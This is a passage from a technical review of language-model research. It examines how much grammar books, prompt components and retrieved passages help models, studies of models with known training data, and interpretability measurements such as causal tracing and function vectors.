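But vocabulary can't be the only thing that matters. The researchers also tried selecting five sentences for each word of the text to be translated, based on shared sequences of letters. This prompt scored 38.9, better than the whole book, while a prompt with all the sentences in the same format, without glosses, scored 26.6. Both covered the same share of the test vocabulary, so the difference must come from the selection or from the length, which was about 850 words for the selected sentences and 15,600 for the full set.

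Length also complicates the comparison between the two parts of the book. The explanations run to about 81,000 words and symbols, against 18,000 for the sentences. Adding the explanations may help with translation but also make the relevant sentences harder to find, in which case the 3.6 points are the benefit minus the harm. Aycock and colleagues found no relation between length and score, but they tested only three prompts, far too few to rule one out. The general description of grammar is almost as long as the explanations, and adding it to the sentences raised the score by 0.6 points, so length alone may not have done much harm here.

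The differences are also small for a test of 100 short sentences. The researchers cite evidence that a gap of about 3 points on a similar measure is needed before more than 90% of people agree that one system is better. The 3.6-point difference barely passes that threshold, and the 0.7-point difference is well below it.

In Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent, the explanations made translation from English worse. The score was 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the sentences, 19.3 with the explanations and 22.2 with the whole book. The explanations therefore have a Shapley value of about −5.5, compared with +7.6 for Kalamang.

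### Later results

Later studies also find that grammar adds little to translation. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested excerpts from two grammar books on Manchu. More detailed explanations improved the translations only slightly, and much less than a dictionary and translated examples did.

In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) tested a 373-page grammar of Kanuri as a translation aid. Kanuri has nearly 10 million speakers but few digital resources. They scanned the book themselves, so it was probably not in any model's training data. Translations were better with the book than without it, but 2,001 sentences extracted from it worked better than the entire book, according to both native speakers and automatic scores. Since the book of more than 300,000 tokens included those sentences,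 its other text apparently made the translations worse. Shaw and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hus and Anastasopoulos on 16 languages, in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with a dictionary and sentences from a grammar book than with the full book.

These results may reflect the models as much as the grammar books. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to translate several rare languages using dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They rewarded it for translations close to the correct ones. With the same kind of prompt, its score on Kalamang, which they left out of training, rose from 25.6 to 34.6 out of 100. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, but the model probably also learned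 to use the aids better.

### Testing more than two aids

Every additional aid doubles the number of possible combinations, so researchers often test only some of them:

| Design | Scores needed for k aids | For 5 aids | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each aid alone | k + 1 | 6 | Each aid's gain with no others present |
| Remove each aid from the full set | k + 1 | 6 | Each aid's gain with all the others present |
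| Full factorial | 2^k | 32 | Every effect and interaction |
| Half of a full factorial | 2^(k−1) | 16 | Average effects, and some interactions |

The first two designs change one aid at a time, and either can mislead. If two aids work only in combination, adding each one alone makes both look useless, while removing either from the full set makes it look responsible for the whole gain. If two aids do the same job, each looks useful when added alone but useless when removed from the full set. For the Kalamang book, the gains from adding each part alone sum to 31.4 points and the losses from removing each part sum to 15.4, while the true total is 23.4.

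A full factorial tests every combination. It also provides everything needed for exact Shapley values. With k aids, the Shapley value of aid i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! ÷ k!] × [score(S with i) − score(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other aids, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of aids in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the aids in S come before i.

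A full factorial design, which tests every combination of components, can be very large if each test takes little compute. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) gave two models "3+2=" after each of 8,192 combinations of instructions and correct or incorrect worked sums, and recorded the probability of the answer "5". Adding up a fixed effect for each component explained 72% of the variation in that probability for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. The remaining quarter or so presumably depends on how the components combine, though all of these results are for a single sum.

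A fractional factorial design saves effort by testing only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to test a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground physics. The four aids were a search tool, a short memory sheet, an optional tool for validating files, and a compulsory check that stopped the agent from finishing with an invalid file. Of the 16 combinations, they tested the eight with an even number of aids (none, two or four).

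In this design, each aid is present in four combinations and absent in four, and every other aid is present in half of each group. The difference between the two groups' average scores is therefore a fair estimate of the aid's average effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search tool lowered the average score on the development tasks by 0.037. The other three aids changed it by at most 0.011 in either direction, which is within the variation between runs.

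Testing only eight combinations makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. The search tool and the compulsory check are both present or both absent in four of the eight, and the same is true of the memory sheet and the validation tool in those same four. If those four had unusually high scores, an interaction within either pair could be responsible. The researchers also tested one combination outside the eight, with every aid except the search tool. The average effects predict a score of about 0.923, and the agent scored 0.911, a difference that is again within the usual variation.

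### Five parts of an agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a full factorial on five components of an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a block of instructions in the prompt. Tool use, for instance, let the model search for information, and reflection asked it to judge its progress after each step. The main test was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. These are some of the scores for word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1:

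| Components | Llama 3.1 8B, one run | Llama 3.1 8B, average of ten runs | Llama 3.1 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection, planning | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

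The smaller model did best with tool use alone. Adding all the other components lowered its ten-run average from 0.233 to 0.177, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu calls this cross-component interference. The ten other combinations for which Liu lists ten-run averages, including the full agent, all scored lower than tool use alone, though four of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

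Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in the single run and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. With the 70B model, the full agent still scored below the best combination, but the gap was not statistically significant. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Stronger models may be better at ignoring instructions that don't help, although these models also differ in other ways.

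Liu also reports many cases in which a component hurts in one combination and helps in another. For example, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.07, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.09. These reversals come from a single run on 100 questions, and the repeated runs cast doubt on them. The combination of tool use, planning, reasoning and reflection ranked third of 32 in the single run, but last of the 11 for which Liu lists ten-run averages. The benefit of combining reasoning and reflection on top of tool use, measured as an interaction, also shrank from +0.126 in the single run to +0.045 over ten runs.

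Liu found that the components' effects were mostly additive. A model in which each component always adds or subtracts the same amount explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and including pairwise interactions made predictions for left-out combinations worse. This is consistent with the paper's emphasis on interference, because Liu counts any component that lowers the score as interference. If planning lowers the score by a few points in every combination, it counts as interference even though it doesn't interact with any other component.

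Most of the 91.6% comes from tool use, which by itself accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 published scores. The other four components together account for about 5%, less than the 8% left over for interactions and chance. The result shows that tool use matters in every combination, but it hardly tests whether the other components' effects are additive.

### Two retrieval pipelines

Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested every combination of four additions to a retrieval system. One, a completeness check, looks for parts of the question that the answer missed, then searches again and rewrites the answer. The other three change the search. One matches the question to headings in the table of contents, another splits the question into smaller ones, and the third adds neighboring text from the same section. Two models answered 24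 questions about long public documents, and a third model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

The system scored 3.60 with none of the additions and 4.35 with all four. The gains and Shapley values below follow from the 16 published averages:

| Addition | Gain when added first | Gain when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | +0.71 | +0.24 | 0.42 |
| Table of contents | +0.30 | +0.05 | 0.18 |
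| Splitting the question | +0.19 | +0.26 | 0.15 |
| Neighboring text | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Chong concludes that an additive model describes the results well, apart from a possible overlap between the completeness check and the table of contents. On average, the completeness check added 0.51 points without the table of contents and 0.27 with it. The difference is −0.24, and Chong reports the interaction as half of that, −0.12, following the usual convention in factorial experiments. The two aids may fill some of the same gaps, but Chong notes that with 11 interactions to test, one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

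"Additive" here refers to effects averaged over many combinations. Summing the gains from testing each addition alone gives an expected improvement of 1.22 points, but the actual improvement was 0.75. Part of this difference is probably noise, because each average has a standard error of about 0.1 and all four gains are measured from the same baseline. If that baseline scored too low by chance, all four gains would be too large.

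The effects also depended on the questions. The completeness check added 0.65 points on questions that required a full list and only 0.09 on the simplest ones, so its average effect would have been different with another mix of questions.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, by Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), covers a much larger system, with eight stages and several options at each, for a total of 30,720 combinations. They planned to test 242 of these, just enough to estimate the 232 parameters of a statistical model with all pairwise interactions. They ran only 167, too few to fit that model, so they compared the sum of separately measured gains with the gain of a combined system.

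The result depended on what Levy and colleagues measured. For retrieval quality, or how highly the search ranks relevant documents, the predicted improvement from the three best changes was 47%, but a system that included all three improved by only 17%. For faithfulness, or how well the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer, the predicted improvement was 28% and the actual improvement was 32%. Levy and colleagues had expected pairwise interactions to explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but the interactions explained less than that.

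Both comparisons are imperfect. In the retrieval quality comparison, the system differed from the baseline by more than the three changes. For faithfulness, the 32% comes from the best complete system found, and picking the best of many tends to exaggerate a gain. A smaller experiment with all 20 combinations of two stages found a weak interaction in faithfulness. Half of the combinations differed from the additive prediction by at least 2 points.

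### Why the studies disagree

All three studies found that average effects predict much of the result, and that some additions contribute little or do harm. The studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

Some of the remaining differences probably depend on whether the aids do the same job. Kalamang explanations and sentences both supply vocabulary, and the completeness check and the table of contents both find missing information, so the gains within each pair overlap. Levy and colleagues suggest that gains in faithfulness added up better because the changes acted at different stages.

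How a system delivers its aids may also matter. Liu's components were all instructions that a small model had to follow at once, with at most 256 tokens for each step. In Chong's system, separate programs did the searching and a separate model did the checking, so the model that wrote the answers had less to keep track of. That answer-writing model was also much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B.

The scale of measurement can also create an interaction. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong and each of two aids halves its errors, whether or not the other is present. Either aid alone reduces the errors to 20%, and both together reduce them to 10%. Each aid alone therefore gains 20 percentage points, but together they gain 30, so the interaction is −10 even though each aid still halves the errors. Chong's scale also limits gains, because a system that already scores 4.31 can't gain more than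 0.69.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

Shapley values divide a score among aids according to a rule, but they don't show how any aid works or whether it is still needed when the others are present. If a prompt contained the same useful passage twice, each copy would get half the credit, even though removing just one would leave the score unchanged.

The results for the Kalamang book were similar. For translation into English, the explanations raised the score by 14.8 points on their own but lowered it by 0.3 when the sentences were already included, so their Shapley value is 7.25. Their value for translation into Kalamang is almost the same, 7.6, even though they raised that score by 3.6 points when added to the sentences. Someone deciding whether to include the explanations would need the separate gains, because the averages don't show this difference.

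The values also depend on how researchers divide the prompt into aids. If Aycock and colleagues had counted the glosses as part of the grammar, some of the credit would have moved from the sentences to the grammar, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

Liu's results show that treating a Shapley value as a description of a mechanism can be misleading. Tool use has by far the largest value on HotpotQA, 0.177, but this isn't clear evidence that the model relied heavily on searching, because the instructions for tool use also contained the command for submitting a final answer. Liu acknowledges that the value reflects both the tools and the ability to submit.

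On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the five values add up to 0.24, the same as the full agent's score, so the agent without any components must have scored zero. In Du, Tian and colleagues' experiment on prompt length, Llama 3.1 8B solved 87.8% of such problems with a short prompt and no tools. The zero is therefore much more likely to come from how the agent had to submit its answers than from an inability to do the mathematics.

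## How do the tests perform on models whose training data is known?

When a model gets a closed-book question wrong, researchers usually can't check whether the answer was in its training data, so they can't confirm what they infer from the error. They can for a few models. Some developers have published the entire training collection, which anyone can search for a given fact. Others have removed certain material before training and compared the result with a matching model trained on everything. Zawalski and colleagues used models with known training data to validate CoDeC, and such models are also the best available check on tests that add or remove context. The check is imperfect because a model may fail to learn a fact that is in its training data, or may work out one that isn't.

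### Searching the training data for each answer

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million web documents. They sorted 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD in three steps:

1. A search program found the 100 documents that best matched the question.
2. Another program looked for the exact text of the correct answer in those documents.
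3. A language model read about 500 words around each match and judged whether they really answered the question.

The last step removes documents that contain the expected answer only by coincidence. For example, South Carolina is the expected answer to a question about who won a women's college basketball championship. The search found a document that mentions South Carolina, but only as the winner of an ordinary game. Gu and colleagues call a question supported if at least one document passes all three steps, and unsupported otherwise. About 66% of the Natural Questions items and 71% of the SQuAD items were supported.

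The official 1.9-billion-parameter model, tested closed-book, gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions items and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. For every 1,000 questions, those rates imply roughly the following:

| | Answer found in training data | Answer not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 130 | 3 | 133 |
| Wrong closed-book | 532 | 335 | 867 |
| Total | 662 | 338 | 1,000 |

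The fact was in the training data for 98% of right answers, so a right answer is strong evidence that the training data included it. A wrong answer is very weak evidence that the fact was missing, because it was missing for 39% of wrong answers and 34% of all questions. On SQuAD the two figures are even closer, at 31% and 29%.

The sorting makes some mistakes, such as counting an answer as missing when the documents word it differently. Gu and colleagues also searched the whole collection without reporting how much of it each model processed, so some supported facts may never have reached the model. If so, a wrong answer would be a somewhat better sign that a fact was absent from training than the table suggests. But the number of documents containing an answer clearly mattered too. In the larger models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents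 as for answers found in at most five.

### What a passage added

Gu and colleagues then supplied passages that contained the answer. For SQuAD they used either 200 words from the training data or the original passage that came with the question. They tested several versions of each model size, and these are the ranges of exact answers to supported questions, in percent:

| Parameters | Closed-book | Passage from training data | Original passage |
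|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3–0.5 | 1.6–2.2 | 4.2–8.6 |
| 1.9 billion | 11.4–12.2 | 46.5–48.3 | 67.2–68.6 |
| 2.2 billion | 14.1–16.7 | 47.6–51.2 | 67.0–72.1 |

The smallest models could recall almost nothing, yet passages hardly helped them because they could barely use the text. Gu and colleagues compare ratios and conclude that smaller models benefit more from passages. On Natural Questions, with a language model grading the answers, a passage multiplied the smallest models' scores by 2.4 and the largest models' by 1.9. However, the smallest models gained about 1 percentage point and the largest about 25.

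The type of passage also mattered. The official 1.9-billion-parameter model gained 35 points from the training-data passages and 56 from the original ones, although its knowledge was the same both times. In another version of this model, an irrelevant passage slightly lowered the judged score on Natural Questions, from 22.6% to 19.4%, while a relevant passage raised it to 49.2%. If the irrelevant passage is treated as a placebo, the relevant passage's gain of 26.6 points consists of −3.2 points from the placebo effect and +29.8 from the passage's content.

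Models could also use passages about facts that the search had not found in their training data. With the original SQuAD passages, the official 1.9-billion-parameter model gave exact answers to 55.4% of unsupported questions and 67.2% of supported ones. Gu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that stored knowledge complements supplied text. But when the judge accepted other wordings, the scores were 68.8% and 73.6%, so more than half of the gap disappeared. How the questions were sorted may explain some of the rest, because a long or unusually worded answer is less likely to appear word for word in the training data and is probably also harder to extract from a passage.

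### Models that never learned the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to stop models from learning facts about particular people, places and organisations. Before training, a program replaced names with labels such as PERSON74. A name kept the same label throughout a document, but the numbering restarted in each document. The program left numbers and dates in place. In a sample of 50 documents, it caught about 87% of the names.

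The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the altered text and the other on the original. They then gave both models further training on each test's own practice questions. On two closed-book tests, the ordinary models scored 11–40% and the knowledgeless ones 0.4–3.9%. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the pair with the most training, 20 billion tokens:

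| Test | Ordinary, closed-book | Ordinary, open-book | Knowledgeless, closed-book | Knowledgeless, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts with a blank to fill in) | 33.8 | 38.9 | 3.7 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD | 27.5 | 49.8 | 1.9 | 56.7 |

The usual inference works here. The two models have the same design and amount of training, and the one that lacks the facts gained far more from the text. It also did better than the other model when both had the text, so it didn't need stored facts to read.

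However, the researchers also replaced the names in the knowledgeless models' test questions. No model could say where PERSON74 was born, even if it had learned the fact under the person's real name, so the near-zero closed-book scores were partly a result of the replacement. An appendix lists the same average closed-book score, 2.9%, with the real names restored. That would show that the models lacked the facts, but the accompanying text describes only open-book retests, so it's unclear whether the researchers repeated the closed-book ones.

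The labels probably also made the open-book tests easier. When the answer is a person, a model can pick out the word that begins with PERSON. On FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, restoring the names lowered a knowledgeless model's score from 93.8 to 89.6. That 4.2-point drop is around half of the knowledgeless models' usual lead over ordinary models on this test.

The lack of stored facts may not be what made these models better readers. In another experiment, the researchers continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while its average open-book score on factual tests rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three-quarters of the way to the 48.1 of a model trained only on anonymised text. Practice at reading about unnamed people may have been enough to improve its reading, although this model also had more training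 in total.

The knowledgeless models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy. After 20 billion tokens of training, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary model. But Cohen and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. This measure may not be equivalent for the two models, because a label is a single token and a real name is often several.

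The knowledgeless models also declined to answer more often. Given passages from a search program, one abstained on 19% of Natural Questions items, compared with 11% for its ordinary counterpart, and still scored higher, 44.9 to 35.7. In one example, the models judged a claim that Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence, and the evidence neither supported nor refuted it. The ordinary model answered "False", while the knowledgeless one correctly answered that there was not enough information.

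### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a subject from the training data instead of names. They filtered out documents about potentially hazardous biology, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and compared them with a matching model trained on the unfiltered data. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of the documents. The tests measured background knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, not the ability to do harm.

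Multiple-choice tests can make a model look knowledgeable when it isn't. On the standard test for this subject, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a partial-input baseline, dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, so that a model can't compare the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

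For the open-book comparison, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of research papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, compares supplying the abstracts to retrieval that always finds the right document. The group suggests that a small gap remained because models perform best when they combine knowledge in their weights with knowledge in the context.

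This is better evidence for that idea than the gap in NanoKnow, because both models answered the same questions. But the open-book test was easy, since Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. The results show that a model can find a stated answer in a subject that barely appeared in its training data, but not that it could follow a difficult technical argument there.

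O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that had learned the subject and were then trained to suppress it. These models did poorly closed-book too, but their scores recovered after more training on unrelated text, while the filtered models' scores did not. The knowledge had apparently remained in the suppressed models' weights. The suppressed models also did poorly with the abstracts in the prompt, even though they had largely kept their ability to read other text. A model's failure on either the closed-book or the open-book test therefore did not show what had happened to the knowledge.

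### Examples of a skill that didn't exist yet

Known training data can also help test what models learn from examples. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They showed a series of such models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved far fewer problems than counterparts trained on web text, which includes code, though larger versions did slightly better.

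Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copies the supplied program with small random changes might also produce the decoder within 100 attempts.

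The large gap between the twins suggests that modern models' success with a few programming examples depends heavily on code they have already seen. Some of the gap may instead come from errors in the scans that supplied much of the old text. In a controlled comparison, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions.

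The same problem affects closed-book tests. The 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than its modern twin, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the difference. Levine and colleagues attribute the rest to scanning errors and to the different mix of subjects. The model also gave some correct details about the United Nations, founded in 1945, so some later information had got past the date limit. Even a restricted training collection may contain facts that its developers believe they have excluded.

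### Do these results carry over to frontier models?

All of these models are far smaller than current frontier systems, and the reasons for closed-book failures probably change with size. Many of nanochat's failures may involve facts that appeared in its training data but were never firmly stored in its weights. Calderon and colleagues found that when frontier models fail, the fact is usually in their weights but they don't recall it. In both cases, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the fact was absent from the training data.

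The effect of removing material seems to grow with model size, at least among small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored near chance on two medical exams. When they removed individual words and phrases, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. The gap was smaller for smaller models. When they removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation.

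Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from examples in the prompt or from a few passages that the filter missed, much as GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. The ability to use supplied text should carry over more reliably, since it was nearly absent in the smallest nanochat models and strong in the larger ones. But a model that can learn from a few passages, or deduce a missing fact from related ones, will also answer more questions whose answers can't be found by searching its training data. A correct closed-book answer from a frontier model may therefore be weaker evidence that the fact was in its training data than the 98% for nanochat suggests.

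## Do measurements inside the model agree with these tests?

When a passage agrees with what a model learned in training, researchers can't tell from the answer alone which one the model relied on. If they have the model's weights, they can look for evidence in its internal calculations.

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward networks store many of a model's facts. The numbers calculated along the way are called activations, and the model predicts the next token from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

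### Methods that intervene and methods that only observe

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, uses three runs. In the first, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one of the saved activations. Then

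indirect effect = probability of the answer with one activation restored − probability in the noisy run

If restoring an activation raises the probability of "Seattle" from 5% to 25%, its indirect effect is 0.20.

Attention knockout instead stops the last token from receiving information directly from other tokens, such as those in the subject of the question. Researchers then measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Both methods are causal because researchers change something inside the model and observe the result.

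A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the correct answer, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, and the probe can't test this because it only reads the activations without changing them.

### Copying an answer that the model already had

Two studies by largely the same team applied these methods to retrieval augmentation: *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) and *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024). Both tested Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-2 on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", whose answer is Dublin. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five short passages, only one of which contained the answer.

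Restoring the feed-forward activations at the last token of the subject had a large effect without the passage, as one would expect if the model retrieves the fact there. The effect was much smaller when the passage was included. Wadhwa and colleagues measured a fall from 0.2 to 0.0375 in Llama 2, on a sample of 50 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report a roughly tenfold fall for Llama 2 and a 35-fold fall for Phi-2.

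Both papers call this a "shortcut", meaning that the model takes the answer from the passage and makes little use of its stored knowledge. Knockouts, which block paths inside the model, gave this some support. With the passage in the prompt, blocking the path from the question's subject to the last token lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Wadhwa and colleagues report that blocking the path from the answer in the passage lowered it by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2.

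This agrees with the behavioural conflict tests, where models usually follow a coherent passage, but the size of the effect is doubtful. When the prompt included a passage, Wadhwa and colleagues added noise to all of it as well as to the subject. Restoring one activation probably helps less when more of the prompt is damaged, so the procedure may explain part of the fall. In their sample prompt, they also tell the model to use the context "and not prior knowledge".

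The knockouts don't rule out the use of stored knowledge either. If the passage and the weights could each supply "Dublin", blocking one source might make little difference, whichever the model normally used. The passage also mentions Boland by name, so the model could have recalled the birthplace from that mention. Blocking the answer in the passage left most of the answer's probability intact, so the model had another route to the answer, perhaps through its weights or through later words that already carried the information.

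The two papers also disagree about how much blocking the subject lowers the answer's probability when there is no passage. In the earlier paper, Wadhwa and colleagues report a drop of 95% in Llama 2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2. Ghosh and colleagues report 20% and 25%, the same figures that Wadhwa and colleagues give for blocking the answer in the passage. One of the papers may have mislabelled them.

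### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Other researchers have looked for the particular attention heads that do the copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes it to a small set of "retrieval heads". A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token, the head gives the most attention to the same token in the relevant part of the prompt. Its score is

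retrieval score = answer tokens that the head copies ÷ all tokens in the answer

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason from it. Which heads are identified depends heavily on the criterion. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared the top 20 retrieval heads in a small Llama model with the top 20 "contextual heads", which control the model's overall attention to the context. Only five heads were on both lists.

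In one case, measurements inside a model change the interpretation of a behavioural result. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-2 XL was given two statements about a capital city, one with the answer it had learned and one with a different answer. The model gave the learned answer 97.6% of the time. The internal measurements suggest that it copied this answer from the first statement rather than retrieving it from its weights, although the behaviour alone looks like reliance on memory. Its stored knowledge may have determined only which statement to copy.

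The same paper sorts heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that a head's role can depend on the prompt. In tests of Gemma 2B on questions about capitals, switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer given in the context by 0.13 when a single sentence supported that answer, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

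The effects of switching off heads also didn't add up, much like the effects of combining aids. When the model was given a coherent false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the three most useful heads raised this to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to control whether a model copied an answer from its prompt or gave one it remembered. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a relevant one. They then multiplied this difference by 30 and added it to the activations for the false answer in new prompts. On PopQA questions, Gemma 2 2B had almost always copied the false answer, but after this change it gave the remembered one up to 66% of the time.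 The best result for the smaller OLMo 2 1B was 25%.

The researchers had chosen questions that the models could answer unaided, so this confirms that a model can follow a false passage while the correct fact is still available in its weights. Pushing the models the other way, from recall to copying, required a multiplier of only 3 and worked at more places in the prompt. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. But their instructions told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have contributed to the difference.

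They targeted the false answer's tokens partly because of an earlier study of ATLAS, a model trained together with its search program. That study, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024), suggested that the subject's tokens help a model judge whether a passage is relevant. An effect at those tokens therefore doesn't always indicate recall.

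### Do the examples teach a task or identify it?

Induction heads were an early explanation of how models use examples. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "Label: negative" and later "Label:", the head makes "negative" more likely. In 2023, two groups independently found another mechanism, which Todd and colleagues called function vectors and Hendel and colleagues called task vectors.

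To make a function vector, researchers give the model many prompts with examples of one task, average each selected head's output across them, and sum the averages. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. The researchers select the heads through another use of activation patching. They shuffle the answers in the examples, replace one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

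Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads active reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

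Earlier work reached a different conclusion largely because it used a different measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads affect this score more than function-vector heads do, but the score is a weak indicator of how well a model uses solved examples. It can even improve when researchers damage the model, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

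Function vectors support the view that examples often identify a task. If a short list of numbers can replace the examples, most of the ability is presumably already in the model's weights. But the vector comes from prompts with examples, so it could also carry something the model learned from them.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind the two processes that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. Recognition heads push the model towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Learning heads favour the correct label over the others. The researchers disabled the top 3% of each kind and averaged the results over seven classification datasets:

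| Heads disabled | Replies that use one of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition heads | Fall from nearly 100% to about 20% | Falls drastically |
| Learning heads | Fall by about 10% | Falls by about 30% |

Changing the prompt gave matching results. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters in the examples' texts, disabling the learning heads had little effect. Disabling the original recognition heads also had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1. They also found that induction heads overlap mainly with recognition heads.

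These results agree with the behavioural evidence that recognition and learning are partly separate. There is weaker evidence that the "learning heads" actually learn from the examples. Yang and colleagues selected these heads because they favoured the correct label, mostly on familiar tasks such as judging film reviews. A head that applied what the model already knew about good and bad reviews would also meet this criterion. The learning heads also gave most of their attention to the new question, as one would expect if they were applying existing knowledge to it.

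Measurements inside models also give some support for distinguishing examples that call for stored knowledge from those that require analysis of a supplied text. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all but one of the models it covers used different function-vector heads for the two kinds of task.

### Internal signals of knowledge and reasoning

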